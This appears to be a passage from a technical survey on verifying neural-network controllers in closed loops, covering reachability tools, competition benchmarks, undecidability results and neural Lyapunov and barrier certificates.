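Ivanov and colleagues tested reachability analysis on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to get up a hill. Trainers usually consider the task solved if the average reward over 100 runs is at least 90. The researchers instead tried to prove that the reward would be at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. They divided this range into 13 intervals and proved the result for 12 of them in about three hours total. In the remaining interval they found an actual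 failure, a run from −0.6 that earned only 88. They also proved that a network-controlled quadrotor stays within 0.32 m of its planned path, which keeps it clear of the obstacles.

Verisig's running time grows in proportion to the number of layers. Ivanov and colleagues also tried a mixed-integer encoding, which was faster on small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth. Verisig cannot handle ReLU, because ReLU does not solve the kind of smooth differential equation that the method relies on. It also passes hundreds of extra variables to a tool that was not designed for neural networks.

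ReachNN and POLAR replace the network with polynomials that Flow*-style methods can combine with the plant. ReLU has no Taylor polynomial at zero, where it has a corner. Bernstein polynomials need only the function's values at evenly spaced points. For ReLU with the points −1, 0 and 1, the Bernstein polynomial is $0.25(1+x)^2$. ReachNN fits a single polynomial to the whole network, which with four points per input takes 1,024 evaluations for five inputs and over a million for ten. POLAR applies Bernstein polynomials to one neuron at a time, so each polynomial has only one variable. Every layer adds to the remainder, and POLAR carries part of the remainders along as symbols to slow the growth of the error.

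NNV, the tool by Tran and colleagues, uses star sets. Its exact mode splits them at every undecided ReLU, so the number of stars grows. NNV can instead enclose each undecided ReLU in a triangle, which keeps a single star but loses exactness. For the one-neuron example, even the triangle gives $[-1, 0.5]$. If the plant is nonlinear, neither mode can give exact results.

The four tools in the 2026 competition combine these ideas in different ways, as Sasaki and colleagues describe:

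- CORA carries polynomial zonotopes through both network and plant and can automatically refine its approximation of individual neurons. Since one shape serves for the whole loop, the relation between state and command survives each step, but the approximation of every neuron still adds error.
- JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. Each suits its task, but the tool has to convert between them in every control period, and a zonotope cannot represent the curved relations in a Taylor model.
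- CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the plant. The bounds run on graphics processors and scale to very large networks. A straight line fits a strongly curved response badly over a large set, so the tool relies on splitting the starting set into many parts.
- immrax doubles the list of state variables, keeping a lower and an upper limit for each, and writes one differential equation for all these limits. A single simulation of the doubled system then encloses every trajectory. This is very fast, but the result is a box. A newer algorithm in the same tool encloses the states in a polytope (a set with flat faces) around a central trajectory.

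### Leaving the step to an optimiser

A combinatorial method describes one step of the loop by linear inequalities and asks a solver for the smallest and largest possible value of each state variable. Some unknowns may only be 0 or 1, which makes this a mixed-integer linear program. For a ReLU with input $x$ between $\ell < 0$ and $u > 0$, output $y$ and switch $z$, the constraints are

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge x, \quad y \le u z, \quad y \le x - \ell(1 - z), \quad z \in \{0, 1\}.$$

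If $z = 0$, the first and third constraints force $y$ to be 0. If $z = 1$, the second and fourth force $y$ to equal $x$. The encoding is therefore exact. In the worked example, a solver finds that $x - 0.5y$ has a minimum of $-1$ and a maximum of $0.5$.

A nonlinear plant must be approximated before its reachable states can be computed. OVERT, an earlier method, encloses each nonlinear function of one variable between two chains of straight segments, one above and one below. Where the function is convex, the upper chain connects points on the curve and the lower chain consists of tangents. Using more segments tightens the enclosure. OvertPoly, introduced by Akinwande and colleagues, combines these enclosures to bound functions of several variables. It stores a lower and an upper value at each point of a grid, divides the grid into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and interpolates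 within each. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes these polyhedral enclosures as the basis of the leading combinatorial solvers.

Solving one step gives only limits for each variable, which form a box, so the next step starts without the relations between variables. Akinwande and colleagues call this concrete reachability. In symbolic reachability, they combine several steps into one program, which keeps the relations but multiplies the number of switches. For the Unicycle benchmark, they solved the 50 steps in five groups of ten. The benchmark's network has 500 neurons, so each program may contain up to 5,000 switches for the network alone.

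Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of switches, but Akinwande and colleagues reported times on their benchmarks comparable to those of a discrete-time version of CORA. Their guarantee is also limited because they model the plant in discrete steps, each adding the current rate of change multiplied by the step length. It covers only this simplified plant at the sampling instants, not the original differential equation or the time between samples.

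### Backward from the target

Instead of asking where the starting states lead, a tool can ask which states lead to a given target. With a disturbance, this question has two versions. Writing $\mathrm{next}(x)$ for the set of possible next states, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, define

$$\mathrm{May}(T) = \{x : \mathrm{next}(x) \cap T \ne \emptyset\}, \qquad \mathrm{Must}(T) = \{x : \mathrm{next}(x) \subseteq T\}.$$

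Suppose the worked example also has a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1, and the target is every state from 0.3 upwards. A state can reach the target in one step if it is at least 0.4, but is certain to reach it only if it is at least 0.8. If the target is unsafe, all states from 0.4 upwards are dangerous, but if it is the goal, only those from 0.8 upwards count as successful.

A safety proof needs an over-approximation of the May set, because it can overestimate the dangerous states but must not miss any. A proof that the system reaches its goal needs an under-approximation of the Must set, because it must not count a state from which the system could fail to reach it.

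Running a network backwards is difficult because many inputs can produce the same command. Bak and Tran avoided this problem for ACAS Xu by rounding the inputs to a grid. Akinwande and colleagues encode one step as a mixed-integer program and use a solver to bound the set of states in the operating domain whose next state lies in the target. Over a large domain, the enclosure of the plant is loose, which makes the bounds loose too. The researchers therefore use the resulting box as a smaller domain, compute a tighter enclosure and solve again. On a benchmark with a six-variable model of a rotating aircraft, repeating this shrank the box's volume by a factor of about 200.

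One way to under-approximate the Must set is to sample points from the enclosing box, keep those that reach the target, and fit a large box within the region they span. States between the samples could still miss the target, so this candidate box is accepted only if a forward analysis shows that every next state lies in the target.

The FABRIC strategy combines forward and backward analysis. If a proof covers $T$ steps, forward analysis handles the first $F$ and backward analysis handles the last $B = T - F$. The system reaches its goal if the forward set after $F$ steps lies inside the backward set of the goal. It is safe if no forward set intersects the unsafe set and the last forward set also intersects none of the backward sets of the unsafe set.

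On the Unicycle benchmark, forward analysis alone took between 19 and 49 minutes, depending on the size of the network. With only the last three of 50 steps done backwards, proving that the vehicle reaches its goal took four to six and a half minutes, and proving safety took the same time to within half a minute. Forward analysis establishes both properties at once, but the two separate proofs together were still 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast. This suggests that the last few forward steps take by far the most time. However, the strategy made the proofs slower on the easy cart-and-spring problem, and on the aircraft model the two proofs together took about twice as long as forward analysis alone. The user also has to choose where to divide the steps.

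Zhang and Xu use a single hybrid zonotope to compute both forward and backward reachable sets. It contains every pair of a starting state and the state $t$ steps later. Restricting the first state to the starting set gives the forward reachable set, and restricting the second to a target set gives the backward one. Both are exact for ReLU networks, but the plant must also be modeled as a ReLU network, and the result doesn't account for any difference between this learned model and the physical plant. Each neuron whose input could be either positive or negative adds a binary variable at each step. To limit the number of these variables, Zhang and Xu rank the neurons by the area of the triangle that would replace the exact ReLU, keep the binary variables where this area is largest, and use the triangle for the rest.

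### A value for every state

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability also works backward from an unsafe set, but it gives each state a number instead of carrying a set. Let $d(x)$ be the distance to the unsafe set, counted as negative inside it. In discrete time, the calculation starts with $V_T(x) = d(x)$ at the time limit and works back with

$$V_k(x) = \min\Bigl\{\, d(x),\ \max_u \min_w V_{k+1}\bigl(f(x,u,w)\bigr) \Bigr\},$$

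where $f$ is now the plant's next state. The value is the smallest distance that the best possible controller can guarantee against the worst possible disturbance. If it is negative, no controller can guarantee safety from that state. In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation of the Hamilton-Jacobi type.

Because of the maximum over $u$, this is a question about the plant and its limits, not any particular network. The hand calculation of the strongest permitted climb in VerticalCAS was of this kind. Setting $u$ to the network's command $N(x)$ instead of maximizing over it gives a statement about one closed loop.

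The usual solvers store the values on a grid covering the whole state space. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, but the six variables of the cruise-control plant need $10^{12}$. Akinwande and colleagues call this growth in grid size the main disadvantage compared with tools such as CORA and Flow*, which compute only the states reachable from a given starting set. The solvers also interpolate between grid points, so the sign of a value near zero proves nothing without a separate bound on the numerical error.

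## How error grows and what the tools can verify

In the forward algorithm, the set a tool computes for one step is the starting set for the next. If that set includes states the system cannot reach, the tool has to follow those states too, and the excess can grow until the set is too large to prove anything.

### Two causes of growth

The dependency problem arises when a variable occurs more than once in a formula and the calculation lets each occurrence take a different value. For $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, interval arithmetic gives $x - x$ the range $[-2, 2]$, although the answer is always 0. The state also occurs twice in the earlier example, $x^{+} = x - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, where the lower limit of the interval falls by another 0.5 in every step while the upper limit stays at 1. After $k$ steps, the two sets are

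$$\text{interval arithmetic: } [-1 - 0.5k,\ 1], \qquad \text{true set: } [-1,\ 0.5^k].$$

After 50 steps, the length of the cruise-control problem, the interval is $[-26, 1]$. Linear bounds with $\alpha = 1$ stay exact throughout.

Interval arithmetic ignores the relation between state and command, which is especially harmful in control because stabilising feedback depends on that relation. Suppose a plant multiplies its state $x$ by 1.1 in every step and the controller adds $-0.3x$. The next state is $0.8x$, so the state converges to zero. If $x$ starts in $[-1, 1]$, interval arithmetic adds $[-1.1, 1.1]$ and $[-0.3, 0.3]$ and gets $[-1.4, 1.4]$. After ten steps the true set is about $[-0.11, 0.11]$, but the computed interval is about $[-29, 29]$. A stronger correction of $-0.6x$ halves the true state in each step, yet the computed interval then grows by a factor of 1.7 per step instead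 of 1.4.

The wrapping effect comes from the shape used to store the set. Suppose a plant with two state variables turns every state by 45° around the origin in each step, starting from the square $[-1, 1]^2$. After one step the true set is a square standing on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as the original square. The next step turns this larger box, so the width grows by the same factor again. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the box is $(\sqrt{2})^8 = 16$ times as wide as the original square. Smaller steps make this worse. If the full turn takes 100 steps, the box ends up about 370 times as wide.

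Wrapping does not occur in the ReLU example, since an interval fits its reachable set exactly. A zonotope would avoid wrapping in the rotation example, because a rotated square is still a zonotope. Nonlinear plants, however, bend sets into shapes that zonotopes cannot fit exactly.

### Long horizons, frequent commands and many variables

A rough model shows when a long horizon is a problem. Let the enclosure have width $w_k$ after $k$ steps, and suppose each step stretches it by a factor $L$ and adds a new error $e$:

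$$w_{k+1} = L\,w_k + e .$$

For a single starting point and $e = 0.01$, the width after 50 steps is just under 0.1 for $L = 0.9$, 0.5 for $L = 1$, and 11.6 for $L = 1.1$. $L$ describes the tool's enclosure of the loop, which may grow even when the loop itself contracts. A tool can continue almost indefinitely if its enclosure also contracts. Otherwise, it fails after a limited number of steps, however small $e$ is.

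A higher control frequency means more steps over the same period, and each step needs a new approximation of the network. In the CartPole benchmark, a cart balances a pole and the controller issues a command every 0.02 s. The specification runs to 10 s, so a proof has to cover 500 evaluations of the network. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024) suggested in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* that most tools failed on the benchmark because of this frequency.

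Splitting the starting set counters both kinds of error, but the amount of computation rises steeply with the number of variables split. Cutting each of $n$ variables into $m$ parts gives $m^n$ pieces, so halving each of twelve variables gives 4,096. Users therefore split only the variables that matter most. For Unicycle, the JuliaReach team cut one position coordinate into three parts and the heading into seven, and left the other two variables whole. The number of pieces also depends on the tool. On the cart-and-spring safety problem, JuliaReach used 240 pieces and CROWN-Reach used 12. On the single pendulum, which has two state variables, NNV used 1,400 pieces in 2024 and JuliaReach used 12 in 2026. The pieces are independent, so a computer can process them in parallel. Splitting the starting set does not help with disturbances that enter later.

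### What no algorithm can decide

Some limits would remain even without approximation error. Katz and colleagues showed that checking a property of a ReLU network on its own is NP-complete, so every known algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. The corresponding problem for a closed loop is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* by building a simple computer out of a network and a plant.

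The computer is a two-counter machine, a program with numbered lines and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each line adds one to a counter, subtracts one unless the counter is zero, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. The last line is STOP. Computer scientists have known since the 1960s that no algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether it ever reaches STOP.

In the construction, the plant's state consists of the current line number $p$ and the two counters. The network reads these three numbers and outputs the values they should have after one instruction, and the plant adopts the output as its new state. ReLU neurons can do all of this. Subtraction that stops at zero is simply $\max(0, c - 1)$. For whole numbers, a test of whether the program is at line $\ell$ can take the form

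$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(p - \ell) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\ell - p)\bigr),$$

which is 1 if $p = \ell$ and 0 otherwise. The loop reaches the target set "$p$ is the line number of STOP" exactly when the program stops, so a tool that always gave the right answer would solve the unsolvable problem. A single starting state is enough for the proof, as is a network with whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. Even one hidden layer suffices if it is wide enough and the network has more inputs and outputs.

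The theorem has limited practical effect because it concerns an unlimited number of steps, while the competition's problems all have time limits. Anyone can find out whether a program stops within 50 instructions, for example, by running it. The theorem also rules out only a method that works for every loop. Proofs about particular loops are still possible, and Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VerticalCAS covers unlimited time.

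Schilling and Zimmermann show that if the plant switches between linear modes, an algorithm can still find a path to the target whenever one exists, by checking paths of one step, then two, and so on. When the target is an unsafe set, this search detects every unsafe system but runs forever on a safe one.

Real machines have no counters that grow without limit, but a bounded range alone would not make the problem decidable. Siegelmann and Sontag had already proved a similar result for networks whose neurons take only values between 0 and 1, which can store unlimited information in their digits.

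### The yearly competition

The competition's category for neural network controllers began in 2019 with three tools (NNV, Sherlock and Verisig) and five benchmarks (*ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, 2019). On average, each tool verified fewer than two benchmarks. The fifth edition had ten benchmarks and was the first in which all the tools ran on the same hardware (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*, 2023). The 2024 edition had five tools and 12 benchmarks, including the new CartPole and navigation problems.

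Anyone can register for the online forum where participants choose the benchmarks. Each team packages its tool so that a shared server can run it automatically. A team may choose its own settings for each problem, including how to split the starting set.

The organisers do not rank the tools. In 2019 they said that the problems were too diverse and the category too new. In later reports they describe their aim as surveying what existing tools can do, and acknowledge that the choice of benchmarks may favour some tools. A ranking would also partly measure how well each team had tuned its tool. In 2024 the organisers proposed an additional comparison on unseen problems without tuning, but the 2026 results still come from settings chosen for each benchmark. Some tools also solve a slightly different problem; immrax, for example, assumes continuous feedback.

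In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues reused the previous year's 12 benchmarks and found the verdicts essentially unchanged. The main improvement was speed. After a rewrite of its Taylor-model libraries, JuliaReach took 14 minutes instead of 40 on a double-pendulum problem and 66 s instead of 232 s on the cart-and-spring safety problem. The benchmark controllers are small, with at most about 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Tools that check networks in isolation can handle much larger networks.

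### Where the tools still fail

The quadrotor benchmark has twelve state variables. Six of them, the positions and velocities, start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and the drone must be at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 at 5 s. CORA verified this in 33 s. CROWN-Reach took 3,466 s and split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove it only for starting values between −0.004 and 0.004, a range 100 times narrower in each of the six variables, so its proof covers a trillionth of the required volume. Simulations suggest that the controller works from the whole starting set, so the obstacle is the imprecise enclosure of the reachable states.

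In CartPole, the cart's position, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero from 8 s to 10 s. CORA proved this after shrinking the starting range of each variable to 40% of its original size, and its results table marks the problem as verified, with an asterisk. With four variables, the smaller ranges cover $0.4^4$, or about 2.6%, of the volume of the original set of starting states.

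In 2024 a tool called GoTube did verify CartPole. GoTube builds its enclosure by solving optimisation problems over the set of starting states, so it does not pass errors from one time step to the next. However, its guarantee is statistical, with a confidence level of 90% in the competition, so Manzanas Lopez and colleagues questioned whether it was fair to compare it with the four sound tools.

No tool has solved the spacecraft-docking benchmark as posed. Its plant is linear and has only four state variables, but the speed limit depends on the distance to the target spacecraft:

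$$\sqrt{\dot s_x^2 + \dot s_y^2} \;\le\; 0.2 + 0.002054\,\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2} .$$

Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear specification, the only one of its kind in the competition. The starting set also leaves almost no room for error. At its nearest corner, where both coordinates are 70 m, the speed limit is 0.403 m/s and the greatest starting speed is 0.396 m/s. A tool that overestimates the speed there by more than 0.007 m/s cannot complete the proof. JuliaReach succeeded with half the range of starting velocities, which lowers the greatest starting speed to 0.198 m/s. CORA's enclosure grew out of control on the full problem, although its simulated runs looked stable.

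In the attitude control benchmark, a rigid body must not rotate into an unsafe set. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified it. The immrax verdict is best treated as unknown until someone reruns the tool, because the "falsified" in the table contradicts the text. The report's closing discussion fits the table, since it lists attitude control among the problems where continuous feedback changes the outcome, but the immrax section presents no violating trajectory. The benchmark's description is also confusing, because it gives the aim as showing that the specification does not hold.

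### CLIPPER: bounding the whole run at once

In September 2026, *Closing the Loop* introduced CLIPPER, a tool that tries to combine the precision of the combinatorial solvers with the speed of linear bounds. It starts from the same polyhedral enclosure of the plant as OvertPoly, with a lower value $L(p)$ at each grid point $p$. CLIPPER replaces the many flat pieces between these points with one plane below and one above. The lower plane is

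$$a \cdot x + b, \qquad b = \min_{p}\,\bigl(L(p) - a \cdot p\bigr).$$

Choosing $b$ so that the plane lies below every grid value makes the bound sound for any slope $a$, so the tool can search for a good slope. Because the plant and the network now have the same kind of bound, CLIPPER can treat all the time steps as one large formula and carry linear bounds back to the starting state and the disturbances.

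In the rotation example this would remove the wrapping effect entirely, because the state after eight turns is a linear function of the starting state. With a nonlinear plant, some wrapping remains. Computing the planes requires the range of states at each step, which CLIPPER gets from a first pass that stores a box after every step. It uses the bounds over many steps, which take more computation, only where the boxes fail to prove the specification.

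If the result is still inconclusive, CLIPPER splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately, a method called branch-and-bound. It can split the range of a state variable at any time step, or split on whether a neuron is on or off. It uses the gradient of the bound to estimate which split would help most. With the same number of pieces, allowing splits in the middle of the run gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the starting set, and took 15 to 25% longer.

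On the competition problems, CLIPPER never split a neuron. In the first pass over Unicycle, only seven of the network's 500 neurons were undecided, and most of the error came from the plant. These experiments therefore don't show how useful neuron splitting is.

The researchers compared CLIPPER with five other tools on 12 problems from nine of the competition's benchmarks, leaving out VerticalCAS, the double pendulum and CartPole. They replaced each continuous plant with one that moves in discrete steps. With these discrete plants, eight of the 12 specifications hold. The table shows how many seconds each tool took to prove each of the eight, with a dash where the tool failed. It omits OVERTVerify, an older combinatorial solver, which proved the same three specifications as OvertPoly but more slowly.

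| Problem | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – | 12.0 |
| Cart and spring, safety | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – | 562 |
| Unicycle | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 | unsupported |
| Navigation, standard controller | 865 | 265 | – | – | unsupported |
| Navigation, robust controller | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – | unsupported |
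| Quadrotor | – | – | – | – | unsupported |
| Docking | – | – | – | – | unsupported |

*Closing the Loop* reports that CLIPPER solved ten of the 12 problems and CORA eight. Those totals include the four false specifications, on which a tool only had to compute a reachable set. CLIPPER proved six specifications and CORA five. CORA was faster on Unicycle and both navigation problems, where the set turns as the vehicle changes heading. The researchers attribute this to the wrapping that CLIPPER's boxes cause when a set rotates. CLIPPER's advantage over the older combinatorial solvers is much clearer, both in speed and in the kinds of network it accepts.

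The comparison is weak evidence of how CLIPPER would perform in the competition itself, where the plants move continuously. CORA verifies the quadrotor in continuous time but failed on the discrete version. CROWN-Reach verifies continuous cruise control in 3 s but failed after the researchers changed its source code to handle discrete steps. The researchers checked each tool's settings against those its own team had used. The only remaining difference was on cruise control, where CORA's competition setting crashed and they had to use another. The change to discrete steps also affects whether some specifications are true. Four are false in the discrete version, but CORA verifies three of them in continuous time (two cart-and-spring problems and the single pendulum). The fourth, the airplane problem, is false in both.

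CLIPPER's largest test was on an emergency-braking system that measures distance with a camera. Earlier work had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, leaving 2,752 undecided. For 1,105 of the settled cells, a simple calculation showed that drag would stop the car in time even if the network never braked, so only the other 11 required analyzing the network.

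## Lyapunov and barrier functions for guarantees without a time limit

The cruise-control proof covers only the first 5 s, so it does not rule out a later collision. Extending the time limit adds steps, and each step can enlarge the enclosure. Engineers can avoid following trajectories by using an older technique from control theory. They look for a function of the state whose value can only change in a favourable direction, and check this for one step of the loop from every state in a region. By induction, this holds for any number of steps.

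### Definitions in discrete time

Let $x^+$ be the state one step after $x$, with the network choosing the command. A set $S$ is an invariant if

$$x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; x^+ \in S .$$

An invariant that contains every starting state and no unsafe state proves safety for unlimited time. Julian and Kochenderfer found one for VerticalCAS when their set of reachable cells stopped changing.

A barrier function describes an invariant by a formula. It is a function $h$ that is negative at every unsafe state and satisfies

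$$h(x^+) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x) \quad \text{whenever } h(x) \ge 0, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1 .$$

The right-hand side is never negative when $h \ge 0$, so the states with $h \ge 0$ form an invariant set. The constant $\alpha$ limits how fast the closed loop can approach the edge of this set. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $h$ can fall by at most a tenth of its current value in each step.

A Lyapunov function $V$ concerns convergence to an equilibrium $x^*$, a state in which the loop stays at rest. On an invariant set containing $x^*$, it must satisfy

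$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \ne x^*, \qquad V(x^+) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x), \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1 .$$

Engineers often compare $V$ to energy that the system loses in every step. With $\kappa = 0.1$, at most about 0.5% of the initial value of $V$ remains after 50 steps. The region of attraction is the set of states from which the loop converges to $x^*$. A Lyapunov function certifies part of this region, usually a sublevel set, which is the set of states where $V$ is below some threshold $\rho$.

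A barrier function proves that the system stays safe, but not that it converges to the equilibrium. A Lyapunov function $V$ proves convergence and shows how quickly $V$ decreases along the way. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) point out in *Neural Lyapunov Control* that convergence alone does not ensure safety, because the system can first move far from the equilibrium. A certified sublevel set of $V$ that contains no unsafe state proves both safety and convergence.

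The earlier worked example, $x^{+} = x - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, shows the difference. Positive states halve at each step and negative states stay where they are, so $[-1, 1]$ is an invariant, and $h(x) = 1 - |x|$ is a barrier function for it. But no Lyapunov function can prove convergence to zero on this interval. The state $x = -0.5$ never changes, so $V(x^+) = V(x)$ there for every function $V$, but the definition requires a decrease. Training $V$ longer would not help, because the loop does not converge from that state. The region of attraction of zero is the half-line $x \ge 0$, where $V(x) = |x|$ works with $\kappa = 0.5$.

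### The checked box and the certified region

Verifiers work most easily on boxes, but a box in which $V$ always decreases need not be invariant, as Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) note in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45° around the origin, as in the earlier rotation example, and also brings it 10% closer to the origin. The function $V(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ then falls by 19% in every step, but the corner $(1, 1)$ of the box $[-1, 1]^2$ moves to $(0, 1.27)$, which is outside the box. With a nonlinear plant, $V$ might increase outside the box, and the state might never return.

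Dai and colleagues therefore certify only the largest sublevel set that fits inside the box. In the example, this set is a disc of radius 1, which covers 79% of the box. This share can be much smaller in higher dimensions, since a ball that touches every face of a cube fills 8% of it in six dimensions and 0.03% in twelve.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, found a less wasteful condition. For every state $x$ in the box $B$, the verifier checks that

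$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad \text{or} \quad \bigl(\,V(x^+) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) \ \text{ and } \ x^+ \in B\,\bigr).$$

The certified region is then the part of the box where $V < \rho$, even if the full sublevel set extends beyond the box. In the rotation example, this region can cover 90% of the box. The condition also applies only to states inside the region, whereas the older method required $V$ to decrease outside it too.

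### Training and checking in a loop

Someone still has to find $V$. Linear plants have a standard solution, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which supplies a linear controller and a quadratic Lyapunov function. For nonlinear plants, Chang and colleagues trained a network to serve as $V$ and adjusted the controller at the same time:

1. Start with the LQR controller, a random network for $V$ and a sample of states.
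2. Train controller and $V$ together to reduce a penalty, which is positive wherever $V$ is negative or fails to decrease.
3. Have a verifier search the whole region for a state that violates the conditions.
4. If it finds one, add that state to the training data and return to step 2.
5. If it proves that none exists, stop. The function is now a certificate.

Soundness depends only on the final check, so training can be rough. The verifier was dReal, an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula about numbers. When dReal reports that no violation exists, the answer is reliable. A violation it reports may be spurious because of its numerical tolerance, but that only adds a harmless training example.

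The loop isn't guaranteed to end, and if it does, the certificate may be useless. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that a network can satisfy Yang and colleagues' condition by making $V$ large almost everywhere, which leaves almost no states in the certified region. To counter this, Yang and colleagues choose states that the region should include and penalise the network for each one left out.

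### The neighbourhood of the equilibrium

At the equilibrium, $V$ is zero before and after the step, so it cannot decrease. Close to the equilibrium, the required decrease $\kappa V$ is smaller than any fixed numerical error. Splitting the region does not remove the difficulty, because some piece always contains the equilibrium, and any looseness in the bounds on that piece makes the check fail. Yang and colleagues changed their verifier to split the region at the equilibrium, where the bounds must be tightest.

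Chang and colleagues instead exclude the states with $\sum_i x_i^2 < \varepsilon$ from the check. Passing the check on the remaining states proves that the system reaches a small set around the equilibrium and stays there. Proving convergence to the exact point requires a separate argument, such as a linear analysis of the loop very close to the equilibrium.

The excluded ball is not always negligible. For a balancing robot with two links, Chang and colleagues verified the conditions up to a distance of 0.5 from the equilibrium with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. By their formula, the ball has a radius of 0.1, a fifth of that distance. (Their pseudocode calls $\varepsilon$ itself the radius, which would make the ball ten times smaller.)

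A numerical tolerance has a similar effect. In a code example by Li and colleagues, the verifier accepts a certificate with $\kappa = 0.1$ if $V(x^+)$ exceeds $0.9\,V(x)$ by less than $10^{-6}$. This proves only that $V$ eventually settles at or below $10^{-5}$.

An error in this exclusion can invalidate a proof. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) includes an aircraft model with six state variables, each between −1 and 1. The check was supposed to leave out only states in which all six variables were below 0.1 in absolute value, which make up a millionth of the volume. Yang and colleagues found that the code left out every state in which at least one variable was that small, which is 47% of the volume. With the corrected code, training on this model no longer succeeded.

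### From pendulums to quadrotors

Chang and colleagues verified an inverted pendulum up to a distance of 6 from upright, measured over angle and angular velocity together. Their table lists 25.5 for learning and 0.6 for the solver's search, presumably in seconds. For a two-link robot, the figures were 6,000 and 458. The proofs for the robot and a ducted-fan aircraft also required slightly relaxed conditions. Yang and colleagues later reported errors and reproducibility problems for systems with more than two dimensions. The controllers were almost always linear, so these results mostly concern neural Lyapunov functions rather than neural controllers.

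Dai and colleagues added a neural controller and also approximated the plant by a network. All the networks used leaky ReLU neurons, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. Every condition is then piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer program can find the worst violation exactly. Training and checking took up to three hours for the pendulum and a day for a quadrotor confined to a vertical plane, which has six state variables. In 10,000 simulated flights, the neural controller brought the quadrotor to its hovering point 9,996 times, compared with 8,078 for an LQR controller. The LQR controller apparently did worse because its design did not account for the thrust limits.

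For a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables, the method of collecting violations failed to finish within five days. Dai and colleagues suspect that the networks overfitted to the collected states. A variant that adjusts the networks to directly reduce the worst violation took 66 hours on average.

Yang and colleagues replaced the slow solver in training with a quick gradient search for violations, and used α,β-CROWN to check the result afterwards. They also handled output feedback, in which the controller receives only some measurements and a second network, the observer, estimates the state. The proof has to treat the estimation errors as extra state variables, which doubles the number of state variables. In the hardest case, a planar quadrotor holds its height using six lidar beams.

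| System | Variables | Box checked by Yang and colleagues (selected limits) | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, full state | 2 | angle ±12 rad | 33 s |
| Path-following vehicle, full state | 2 | ±3 in both variables | 39 s |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | angle ±72°, angle error ±18° | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor, full state | 6 | position ±0.75, tilt ±90° | 1.1 h |
| Planar quadrotor, lidar | 8 | height ±0.1, tilt ±36°, height error ±0.05 | 8.9 h |

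For both quadrotors, the older condition on the whole box was hopeless, because the gradient search always found a violation during training.

Shi and colleagues then used the verifier's bounds during training. Collecting violations removes bad states but can leave a network whose bounds are too loose for a quick proof. Their method, certified training with branch-and-bound, divides the region into boxes and trains the networks to improve the proven bound on each box. It splits any box that remains unproved, and the final verification starts from the resulting boxes. Verification of the full-state quadrotor fell to 49 s, with a region of attraction 16 times as large. For the lidar version, the time fell to 0.8 hours and the region grew by a factor of 164. If these factors compare volumes, the lidar region is less than twice as wide as before in each of its eight dimensions. In their 2026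 tutorial, Li and colleagues report a smaller gain for the planar quadrotor, with verification five times as fast.

The tutorial applies the same verifier to neural barrier functions in continuous time, where $h$ must satisfy $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$ wherever $h \ge 0$. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 exact method for ReLU barrier functions and a 2025 method based on linear bounds. They also cover control barrier functions, which require only that some permitted command satisfies the condition at each state. Like a Hamilton-Jacobi value, a control barrier function describes the plant rather than a particular network.

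### Objections and replies

A certificate guarantees behavior only for the model used to prove it. Dai and colleagues' learned model of a three-dimensional quadrotor was comparatively inaccurate because a better one would have been too large for the solver. When they simulated the quadrotor with the original equations, $V$ sometimes rose, which the certificate rules out for the learned model. The quadrotor still reached its hovering point every time, but the certificate did not guarantee this.

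One reply is to include the error in the proof. Li and colleagues allow a disturbance that adds at most $v$ to the value of $V$ in each step:

$$V(x^+) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x) + v .$$

The states with $V \le \rho$ still form an invariant set if $v \le \kappa\rho$ and no step leaves the box. For example, in the loop $x^+ = 0.8x + w$ with $|w| \le 0.1$, choosing $V(x) = |x|$ gives $\kappa = 0.2$ and $v = 0.1$, so the state approaches the interval $[-0.5, 0.5]$ but need not converge to zero. This guarantee is weaker, but it covers every plant whose error stays within the bound.

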